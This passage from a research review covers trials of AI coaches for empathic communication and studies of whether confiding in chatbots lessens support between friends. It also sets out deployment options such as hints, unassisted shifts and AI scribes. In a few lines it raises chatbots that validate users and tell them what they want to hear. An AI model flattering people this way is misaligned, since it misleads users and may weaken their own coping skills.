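*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment called Lend an Ear. The researchers asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI character in three four-minute text conversations. The character had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, or had a parent who had cancer or had just died. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Between conversations, one group received nothing, a second watched short videos by a communication expert (90 seconds in total), a third read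 about 120 words of personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions, and a fourth received both the videos and the coaching.

Software scored six behaviours. Suppose a friend says she has lost her job. Three kinds of reply tend to help: asking her to say more ("What's been hardest?"), acknowledging the feeling ("That sounds frightening") and showing that you understand ("After ten years there, you expected better"). Three others tend to make people feel unheard: giving advice she didn't ask for ("Update your CV tonight"), turning to yourself ("It happened to me too") and playing the feeling down ("You'll soon find something else"). The total score is the marks for the first three minus the marks for the other three. In the first conversations it ranged from −11 to 12, with a standard deviation of 4.1.

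The table counts people as reliably better or worse if their score changed by more than one person's score normally varies between conversations.

| | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Average gain over the no-feedback group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 points |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 2.9 points |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% | 3.7 points |

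Nearly four in five people with the AI coach did not reliably improve, partly because a four-minute chat is a rough test and only a large rise counts. The coached group's average gain was d = 0.7, measured against the spread of scores in the first conversations. Kumar and colleagues give 0.98 because they used a smaller standard deviation. The videos reduced unwanted advice about as well as the coach did, so people may need very little teaching to learn that rule. People who had three conversations without feedback hardly changed.

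Participants' answers to questionnaires about how empathic they were, completed beforehand, explained less than half a percent of the variation in their scores. Their ratings of their own conversations didn't predict the scores any better. 87% said they had shown that they understood the other person "quite a bit" or "very much", but the software's ratings agreed in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't express it in ways that come across. The size of the gap depends on how strict the software was, and people may have felt less for an AI character than they would for a friend. But these factors don't as easily explain the lack of any relationship between the two sets of ratings. If that finding holds outside the laboratory, a kind carer could lose the ability to show kindness without noticing.

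The same model, GPT-4o, played the character, coached the participants and scored them, and the coach taught the behaviours that the scoring rewarded. To check the scores, the researchers showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores were one point apart, 73% when they were five points apart and 93% when they were ten apart, so large differences in score matched human judgments. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a conversation held after AI coaching about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve gives about 58% for a gain of 2.9 points. The observers also weren't the people seeking comfort.

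Coaching did not make people sound alike, though that is a reasonable worry when thousands of helpers learn from one model. In the coach-only group, participants copied a whole phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3% of conversations, but about a quarter of conversations contained a short run of the coach's words, such as "it sounds like". Participants' messages remained much more varied than those AI models wrote for the same task.

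All of this took about 20 minutes. The last conversation came shortly after the last feedback, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted a week.

### Practice with and without feedback

Coaching tools combine practice with feedback. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of the two matters. They recruited 94 novices with less than a year's counselling experience, most of whom had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling. In a 75-minute online session, each novice chatted by text with one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and chatted with a third for another ten. The patients were a man estranged from his parents and alone after the holidays, a veteran trying to reconnect with his children, and a young person whose parents favoured a sibling.

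During the middle session, a random half of the novices could also see feedback from a system called CARE. It labelled the strengths and weaknesses of each message they sent, explained what might work better and offered an alternative. The researchers trained the feedback model on comments by psychotherapy supervisors.

Other software then counted the messages in which a novice used a skill well or gave poor suggestions. The table shows how the shares of these messages changed, in percentage points, between the first and last chats. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

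| | Practice alone | Practice and feedback | Gap between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4* | 0.72 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4* | +3.7 | 0.20* |
| Strong questions | +2.4* | +6.6 | 0.22* |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5* | 0.02* |

The group with feedback improved at reflections and questions, but not significantly more than the group that practised alone. Feedback had its clearest effect on empathy, where about two-thirds of the difference between the groups came from a decline among people who practised alone (d = −0.52).

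Louie and colleagues' main explanation is that novices learned from the patients' reactions. The researchers had instructed the patients to be sceptical of advice, so novices in both groups gave fewer poor suggestions. But the patients did not react differently to empathy, so novices who practised alone had no reason to keep offering it. The last patient was also less open about feelings, which prompted more fact-finding questions. Everyone met the patients in the same order, so the change of patient, rather than learning, may explain part of the decline. It can't explain the gap between the groups, because both talked to the same patients.

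Simulated patients that react unrealistically can teach trainees habits that fail with real people. Real people respond to being understood, though not always honestly. One participant doubted the simulated patients' endless refusals, because real clients often agree with a suggestion "just to get you to shut up". Trainees may not realise they are learning the wrong habits. Those who practised alone became significantly more confident in their listening skills even as their empathy scores fell.

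The feedback had drawbacks too. One novice, criticized on six of seven replies, felt that no reply would ever be good enough and worried about becoming an "off the shelf counselor". Another, who had worked with addiction, thought the feedback on the veteran's case kept calling for empathy when the counselor should have been worrying about the safety of the veteran's children. Some participants felt less secure once the feedback was gone, so people can come to depend on an AI coach as well as on a copilot.

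### Comparing one's own reply with the AI's

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports CARE's next trial, a five-week classroom study of 25 students on a graduate psychotherapy course. The students practised aloud with AI patients written for each week's topic, including a young woman who played down her suicidal thoughts and a man who had fallen in love with his therapist.

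In this trial, the software chose a review activity at random each time a student finished a practice session. The typical student was assigned an activity this way seven times over the five weeks, so the researchers could compare what followed each activity across many sessions. An ordinary trial with four groups would have had about six students in each, too few to learn much. Because each student tried a mixture of activities, the design captures only short-term effects and can't show what five weeks of one activity would have done.

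In the four activities, students either saw AI feedback or didn't, and they reflected either on the whole session or on particular lines. In the version with both AI feedback and reflection on particular lines, students saw their own reply next to the AI's alternative. They described the important differences, considered how the patient might have reacted to the alternative, and wrote what they would say now.

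Students rated how much they had learned at 5.90 out of 7 after this comparison, against 4.61 after reflecting on the whole session without feedback, a difference of 1.29 points (margin of error 0.29 to 2.29). Feedback with whole-session reflection produced no clear gain, and neither did line-by-line reflection without feedback, so the benefit seems to come from combining feedback with line-by-line reflection. But students rated only 91 of their 171 sessions, and a software fault hid the questions in almost half of the whole-session reviews. Including the affected sessions reduced the advantage to 1.00 point, which was still significant.

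Students completed the writing in only 16 of 88 line-by-line reviews and one of 48 whole-session reviews. Of the 17 replies they reconsidered beside an AI alternative, they rewrote ten as a blend of both, replaced five with the AI's wording and kept two. Without an alternative to look at, they kept five of ten. A helper who blends the two has to decide what is better about each, which is closer to practising the skill than sending the AI's draft unchanged.

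The results were less encouraging in the students' next practice sessions, which often came about a day or a week later. The share of strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower after the side-by-side comparison than after whole-session reflection without feedback. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were resisting the AI's advice and trying other approaches. That is possible, since the course had moved beyond basic listening to problems such as ending therapy, and students complained that the feedback was repetitive and narrow. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared four skills across three activities, and twelve comparisons have a nearly even chance of producing at least one false positive.

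None of the activities significantly improved any of the four skills. The trial's main positive result is therefore about how much students thought they had learned. Such judgments can be wrong, as they were for the Turkish students who practised maths with an AI tutor and thought they had done better when they hadn't.

### Tests with human actors and examiners

All three experiments used software for scoring. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 sources and warned that when AI both trains and scores people, part of any gain may come from learning the AI's criteria. In the CARE experiment, the scoring software was trained on the same collection of expert comments as the coach. In a smaller study, *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*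 (2026), the 22 novice counsellors who received AI feedback improved considerably more than the 21 who did not, but the study has the same weakness because the researchers' own model produced the scores.

A trial with human judges gives more convincing evidence. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, randomly assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend half an hour either practicing with SOPHIE, an AI that plays a patient with advanced cancer and gives feedback, or reading about the same skills. Before and after, participants talked by video with an actor playing a cancer patient. The actor and four other raters, none of whom knew who had trained with the AI, scored each conversation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the SOPHIE group improved by 9 points more than the reading group (95% confidence interval 4 to 14),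 and by 7 points more on empathy. The gains therefore carried over to conversations with a human actor. But the reading group had no practice, so the trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback, and it did not test people again later.

SOPHIE's developers have since automated the scoring too. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), an AI rater that read only transcripts agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. The 59 participants scored higher in their second conversation than in their first, but the study had no comparison group. Only 47% disagreed that it was hard to feel real empathy with an AI patient. Such difficulty may matter more for learning to notice how someone feels than for learning what to say.

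AI patients may help mainly because they make practice easier to get. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, students who practised with AI patients scored higher than those who practised with actors, but they also completed more rounds of practice in the same time. Much of their advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the extra practice.

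The longest trial found no clear benefit. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, used a coin toss to assign 50 British medical students to either their usual course or the same course plus an AI patient. The AI group was asked to do at least ten 20-minute sessions over three months. Examiners scored all the students in their normal practical exams, a year apart. The AI group improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 22 students in one group and 28 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect (about d = 0.8). The students already had feedback from instructors on their course, and the simulator seems to have offered automated feedback only in later versions. If so, the result fits the CARE experiment, in which practice without feedback did little good.

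The best evidence on what happens after coaching stops comes from an earlier experiment by Tanana and colleagues, described by da Silva and colleagues, with 151 people who weren't therapists. While participants were getting feedback from an AI coach, their share of reflections was 91% higher than the comparison group's, and it was still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. None of the 2026 trials described here tested helpers again weeks or months after their coaching ended.

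*AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports on work by the Harvard psychologist Amit Goldenberg on reappraisal, which means helping someone see a bad experience in a less painful way. People and GPT-4 both wrote reappraisals of short stories, such as one about a friend who forgot a promised birthday dinner. Raters judged GPT-4's to be more effective, empathic and novel than 80% of those written by people, though its advantage shrank when they knew an AI had written them. Despite its title, the article describes no training for caregivers and no measure of a lasting effect. Goldenberg suggests that AI could offer wording to hotline volunteers who freeze when a conversation turns dark, which would assist them in the moment rather than coach them.

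### Therapists with real clients

Malins, Figueredo and Saxon (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, gave nine therapists a ten-week programme with 32 hours of training and practice. Software analysed recordings of their sessions with clients and predicted how well each client would do, and the therapists used this feedback to choose which weaknesses to work on. Their therapeutic skill scores rose sharply. The share of clients whose depression reliably improved rose from 58% of the 97 seen in the ten weeks before the programme to 61% of the 79 seen during it. For anxiety, the share rose from 65% to 75%.

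Neither change in clients' results was statistically significant. Reliably detecting even a ten-point improvement in anxiety would take about 325 clients in each period. The study also had no comparison group, so the therapists' own gains could partly reflect enthusiasm or the human training that came with the software.

Improving helpers' skills may also benefit clients less than one would hope. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* draws on a randomised trial by Weck and colleagues in which trainee therapists treated people with major depression. Trainees who received scores and suggestions from independent human raters became more competent than those who didn't, but their patients' depression did not improve more, and their relationships with patients were no better. Earlier research also found a weak link between therapists' competence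 and patients' recovery. The trial leaves open whether coaching would do more for untrained volunteers, who have more to learn.

A larger trial of AI feedback for therapists has been running in community clinics in Philadelphia. Decentrialz's *AI Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists an enrolment of 449 patients and an end date of January 2026. The software rates how closely therapists follow cognitive behavioural therapy, so the trial may show more about adherence than about comforting patients.

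Malins and colleagues also found that few clients allowed their sessions to be recorded, because they had concerns about AI and did not trust the system. Software can't coach a therapist on real sessions without those recordings, a problem that training with simulated patients avoids.

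## Chatbots as a substitute for support from friends and family

Friends, partners and relatives give most emotional support, usually without pay, training or supervision. No employer decides whether they use AI, but they could still lose practice if the people who used to confide in them turn to a chatbot instead.

The argument is that when people take their troubles to an AI, they ask their friends for comfort less often, so the friends get less practice and eventually become worse at comforting people or less willing to try. This could reinforce itself, because a clumsy or reluctant friend gives people another reason to prefer the chatbot.

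Surveys show that the first step is happening on a large scale, and experiments support part of the second. The third follows almost automatically if the second is true, though nobody seems to have counted how often people turn to their friends for comfort. There is hardly any evidence on the fourth.

### How people start confiding in a chatbot

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. In France, a January 2026 survey by the research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 used an AI for psychological support or had one as a friend or romantic partner. Such relationships were more common among people who felt distressed or lonely.

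Shi and colleagues argue that most people don't set out to get comfort from an AI. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help write a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague while explaining the problem, and gets sympathy along with the draft. In data from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about 3% of conversations involve emotional support, a small share of an enormous total. The evidence that people start using chatbots this way unintentionally comes largely from posts in a Reddit community about AI companions. Its members have presumably become attached to an AI, so their experiences may not be typical of people who got one kind reply and thought no more about it.

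Many people who vent to a chatbot while drafting an email would never have called a friend about it. In those cases the chatbot adds support without replacing any, unless the experience changes whom they turn to next time.

### Choosing between an AI and a stranger

For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,951 people for a survey and two experiments. In the experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or a human partner for a five-minute text conversation, so some people didn't get the partner they wanted. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. The human listeners had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive.

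After exclusions, the results cover 944 people who shared an experience. Those who chose an AI and got one rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue than people who talked with a stranger did. Those who wanted a human and got an AI rated it higher only on satisfaction, and only slightly. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases, so the difference probably came from what people expected. This suggests that the higher empathy ratings AI often gets in comparisons with humans depend partly on people wanting to talk with an AI.

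After the conversation, 70.1% of participants who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to return to the kind of partner they have just tried. The table also shows what the same people had chosen before the conversation, calculated from the numbers in each group.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
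|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who became keener on humans after talking with a stranger. The AI group's overall preference barely moved, although talking with an AI led some people who had wanted a human to prefer an AI. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so its results can't establish how much people's answers would have shifted anyway.

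Fear of judgement may explain the effect of talking with a stranger. Participants expected an AI to be less judgemental than a person, and this expectation was one of the two strongest predictors of choosing an AI. After the conversation, they rated the stranger as far less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). They got no more emotional support than they had expected, and people who had wanted a human got less. A friend might have done better or been harder to confide in.

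In a separate study that the team ran with OpenAI, 981 participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both.

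| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In this study, "a human" could mean a friend or a therapist, so the result is more relevant to friendship than the experiments with strangers are. Even after a month of daily personal conversations with a chatbot, far more people would choose a human than an AI. The personal-topic group was more favorable to AI at the start, perhaps because people who disliked confiding in a chatbot had dropped out. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial preferences, but that can't fully correct for differences between those who stayed and those who dropped out.

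Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards. But people who confide more also get more validation, so the validation itself may not be why they chose an AI.

### Time with friends and family

People who say they prefer AI haven't necessarily stopped calling their friends. The best evidence on behaviour is a French trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). The economists asked half of the 12,365 adults in the trial to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

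*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Because the assignment was random, the conversations probably caused these changes. However, people who turn to a chatbot of their own accord may react differently from participants who were instructed to use one.

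People may see their friends less because they feel worse after using a chatbot. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to go out or call somebody. The four-step argument instead assumes that people withdraw because the chatbot has met their need for comfort. In either case, their friends would get fewer chances to help.

Other studies are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data from the month-long OpenAI study and found that participants socialised slightly less with real people by the end. The study had no group that didn't use AI, so the decline could have been due to holidays or the season. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have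 caused the difference.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played games for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger, so it may have missed a small effect like the one in the much larger French trial.

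Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries up to four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated later, and isolated people later used chatbots more. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more over time, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

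### A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal

Another trial compared what people say to a chatbot with what they say to each other. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-semester student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care.

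404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. The paired students had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which may have helped. Most of the students were not very lonely to start with, so the result may not apply to very lonely people.

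Texting Sam did improve students' mood straight afterwards. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) found a similar short-term benefit, with loneliness ratings about a fifth lower after a daily chatbot session than before it. That relief may explain why people go back to a chatbot that doesn't make them less lonely in the long run.

The researchers also analysed the messages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam offered more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to another student. Sam had no first-semester troubles to ask about. The students who texted a peer could give comfort as well as receive it, and a third of them swapped contact details at the end.

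This suggests that people who confide in a chatbot get less practice at supporting others, as do the friends who no longer hear about their troubles, if the chatbot replaces conversations in which they would also have had to listen. The four-step argument leaves out the loss to the person confiding. The study measured how much empathy students expressed, not how skilfully, and did not test whether two weeks with Sam made them worse at comforting people.

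### Whether the skill fades

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and MIT professor, has written about people's relationships with computers since the 1980s. In passages from her book *Artificial Intimacy* (September 2026), quoted in *How AI Chatbots Are 'Deskilling' Human Empathy* (Cole, 2026), she argues that chatbots spare people the tiring give-and-take of a relationship and the fear of judgement or abandonment. Through using them, she writes, "we lose the skills required to interact with humans", and the chatbot begins to seem the better option. She also objects that companies profit from keeping people at their screens with "seemingly loving entities" that don't care about them.

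The French trial and the messages to Sam are consistent with parts of this account. The experiments with strangers suggest that the drift away from people is reversible, at least early on, because five minutes with a person made people more willing to choose a person again. None of these studies can support the claim about lost skills.

*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, treats the same idea as an open question. It quotes Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who calls the worry "emotional offloading". Ong says that if he took every problem to an AI that told him what he wanted to hear, he would not develop the skills to cope on his own.

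Young adults do describe such losses. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74 of whom said they felt dependent on them. One participant described someone they knew as "not able to communicate with someone without asking a chatbot what to speak", and another thought that relationships suffered because people consulted each other less. A participant who felt dependent used AI to help console friends and family, much as the Indian crisis counsellors used their copilot.

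The questions were directly about dependence, which encouraged participants to describe harm. Their remarks about fading social abilities were mostly guesses about other people, and they wrote more about losing their ability to think for themselves than about losing social abilities. The typical participant who felt dependent somewhat disagreed that they used chatbots to manage their feelings.

Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young adults with mild to moderate distress to design a chatbot they would want. Several wanted one that would withdraw as they improved, or, in one participant's words, "take the training wheels off". Another suggested it stop answering when someone kept asking the same question. But the scenario that prompted these ideas already described an AI intended to help people need it less over time, so the ideas came partly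 from the researchers.

One participant had learned from a chatbot how to structure a disagreement with family and now knew it by heart, which sounds like a gain in unassisted skill. Another felt more confident in arguments when ChatGPT agreed with him, and would suggest the other person ask it too.

None of the studies of chatbot users described here measured how skilfully the users or their friends supported other people. The researchers measured preferences, loneliness, time with others and people's descriptions of themselves and those around them. A trial like the French one could test users' skill by asking them to comfort a simulated friend at the beginning and end, as in the Lend an Ear experiment. Ordinary people in that experiment learned to do this better in about 20 minutes. The trial would need a comparison group, because people were speaking less long before chatbots. The amount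 people spoke fell by about 28% between 2005 and 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

Testing whether friends lose skill would be harder, since each may miss only a few conversations a year because of chatbots. But those conversations may be unusually good practice, because a friend, unlike a crisis volunteer, often finds out how the person was the next day and can try something different next time.

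### People with no one to ask

The main reply to Turkle is that many chatbot users are not turning away from other people. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, users asked when they turned to a chatbot usually answered "When I'm alone". They talked to chatbots late at night, during insomnia, or in the gap after a meeting. If nobody else was going to listen, the chatbot did not take away a friend's chance to practice giving support.

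Elizabeth Dunn, the student trial's senior author, similarly says in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that students have many chances to meet people, and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as some older adults. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

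However, someone who is alone at midnight may still have friends. They may tell a chatbot about an argument and then tell a friend at breakfast, or they may feel well enough by then not to mention it. If they don't mention it, the friend loses a chance to listen, even though nobody chose the chatbot over them. Surveys that ask only whether people were alone can't show whether they talked to a friend later.

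People who really do have few friends may face a different risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which they use companion apps intensively, see even less of other people and become lonelier. That evidence is correlational, and Folk and Dunn's broader measure of connection supports only the first part, that isolated people turn to chatbots. A chatbot might break the circle by encouraging such people to contact someone they know, but those with nobody to contact would first need to meet people, as the paired students did.

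## Ways to deploy AI that keep people practising

Helplines, clinics, software companies and legislators have at least six ways to use or limit AI in organised care while leaving the comforting to people. Nobody makes these decisions on behalf of friends. The evidence for most of these approaches is indirect and comes from novices learning a skill, from doctors and, in one case, from airline pilots.

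### Comment after the conversation

Because an AI coach comments only after a conversation, the helper keeps practising and gets the correction that everyday counselling lacks. Novices improved quickly in the coaching experiments, but it is unclear how long their gains last. A coach could still shift helpers' attention from the person to a procedure if they write to get a good score.

The main drawback of coaching counsellors after a conversation is that it comes too late to help the person in that conversation. It also doesn't help a counsellor who has three chats open and can't think what to say. Counsellors may therefore object to it as strongly as managers do. Pham and colleagues report that in the Indian hotline's survey, 80.4% said the copilot made them more efficient and 89.3% expected to keep using it. Coaching also takes helpers away from callers, and many skip it when it isn't part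 of their paid or scheduled hours.

Pham and colleagues suggest simulated clients and structured feedback to protect against deskilling. They point to a similar debate in medicine, where some teachers want trainees to learn to write clinical notes before they use AI to write them. A helpline could likewise withhold AI-drafted replies from new volunteers until they can manage a conversation alone.

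### Hints, and drafts that come second

Pham and colleagues concluded that asking counsellors to approve or edit a copilot's complete drafts may favour efficiency over engagement. They suggest that the copilot could instead offer a nudge, a single sentence of empathy or a safety warning. A hotline could also limit the number of drafts per conversation or allow them only at certain stages. They tested none of these ideas, and they say it is unclear whether hints would save as much time as drafts.

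Another option is to show the AI's draft only after the counsellor has written a reply. The counsellor still has to find the words, which is the hardest part, and can then compare the two versions while the client's message is fresh. The psychotherapy students who made such comparisons after practice sessions did not measurably improve, and hints only kept the Turkish maths students from falling behind. Both designs therefore seem more likely to preserve a skill than to build one.

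Some home care workers already get such prompts. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) describes Sensi.AI, which analyses sound in the home for early signs of agitation in people with dementia and prompts the worker with advice on how to respond. The worker still has to calm the person. The report warns that such tools can raise false alarms or miss a tone of voice, and says workers should treat an alert as a reason to look more closely. The prompts also add to the number of phone alerts, which were the Swedish care workers' most common complaint.

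The strongest objection to hints is that someone who is suicidal shouldn't have to wait longer, or get a worse reply, so that a volunteer can practise. A safety warning partly answers this, because it reminds the counsellor to ask about danger but leaves the wording to them. But writing a reply and then reading the AI's draft takes longer than doing either alone, so managers who judge the tool by the number of chats it allows would probably resist this approach.

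### Regular work without the tool

Airlines have dealt with automation eroding skills for decades. On most flights, pilots steer by hand only during take-off and landing, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has identified fading manual skills as a safety risk.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Pilots should occasionally fly a whole departure or arrival this way, with the captain deciding when, based on the weather, traffic and the crew's condition. The FAA also recommends testing manual skill regularly and including surprises, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not show their real ability. One suggested test is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the usual guidance. The advice is not legally binding. It warns against quotas, such as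 10 hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with and without automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft mostly held up, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Without earlier scores, the researchers could not show that the pilots had once been better, though all 16 had trained extensively in this kind of navigation.

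Manual control can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. These results are compatible with the first study, which counted only large deviations, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, and would have missed smaller declines in skill.

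If counselling is similar, counsellors may keep their kind phrasing longer than their ability to notice what a caller has left out or to judge when to ask about suicide. A test that rated only the wording of replies would then miss the more dangerous loss. A better test would give the counsellor a simulated client who is hiding something important.

The pilots' experience also suggests that limiting AI to hints is not enough to maintain people's skills. Casner and colleagues thought that steering by hand while following a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, probably does not keep pilots good at reading their instruments. A counsellor who writes every sentence but relies on software to suggest asking about a client's sister is in a similar position. Working some hours without any help would give the counsellor practice in deciding what to ask.

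Unassisted practice may meet resistance, as it has at airlines. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of about two dozen airlines, in which 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on passenger flights. Respondents commented that pilots avoided it because they feared that monitoring software would flag their mistakes, and that less experienced pilots practised least. Counsellors would probably avoid unassisted shifts for the same reason if the results affected their appraisals. A helpline could reduce this fear by sending individual scores to a coach and only averages to managers. Clients may get slower or clumsier replies on those shifts.

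### Software for the paperwork

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the notes, which the clinician then checks. The clinician still holds the conversation, so scribes don't take away practice in listening. They may also help clinicians focus on the person instead of the notes. It is still unclear whether clinicians use the time they save to listen.

The first randomised trials suggest that AI scribes don't free up much time for doctors to reallocate. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual routine for two months. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual routine, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors given the first scribe had been spending about four and a half minutes on each note, according to the trade magazine 24x7, so it saved them roughly 25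 seconds a note. Doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. They also reported that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally".

The effect on exhaustion looks more promising. Doctors with either scribe scored better on a burnout questionnaire, although larger studies are needed to confirm this. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second trial, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves. Their exhaustion and detachment from patients fell, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes and had less burnout and spent less time on notes.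 Less exhausted doctors may listen better, but none of these results measures listening.

A much larger study from 2026 did look at what happened to the saved time, comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that users spent somewhat less time on records during the day, but no less outside working hours. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, so those who took up the scribes may have been keener or busier. A commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* warned that health systems would waste the benefit if they used the saved time only for more visits.

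Some of the time that AI scribes saved went to additional patients, and there is little evidence that it went to longer or better conversations. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians said after 30 days that they could focus more on patients, but the study had no comparison group. Patients' own views would be better evidence. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, a trial registry entry, describes a plan to compare patients' ratings of communication with doctors who had a scribe and doctors who did not.

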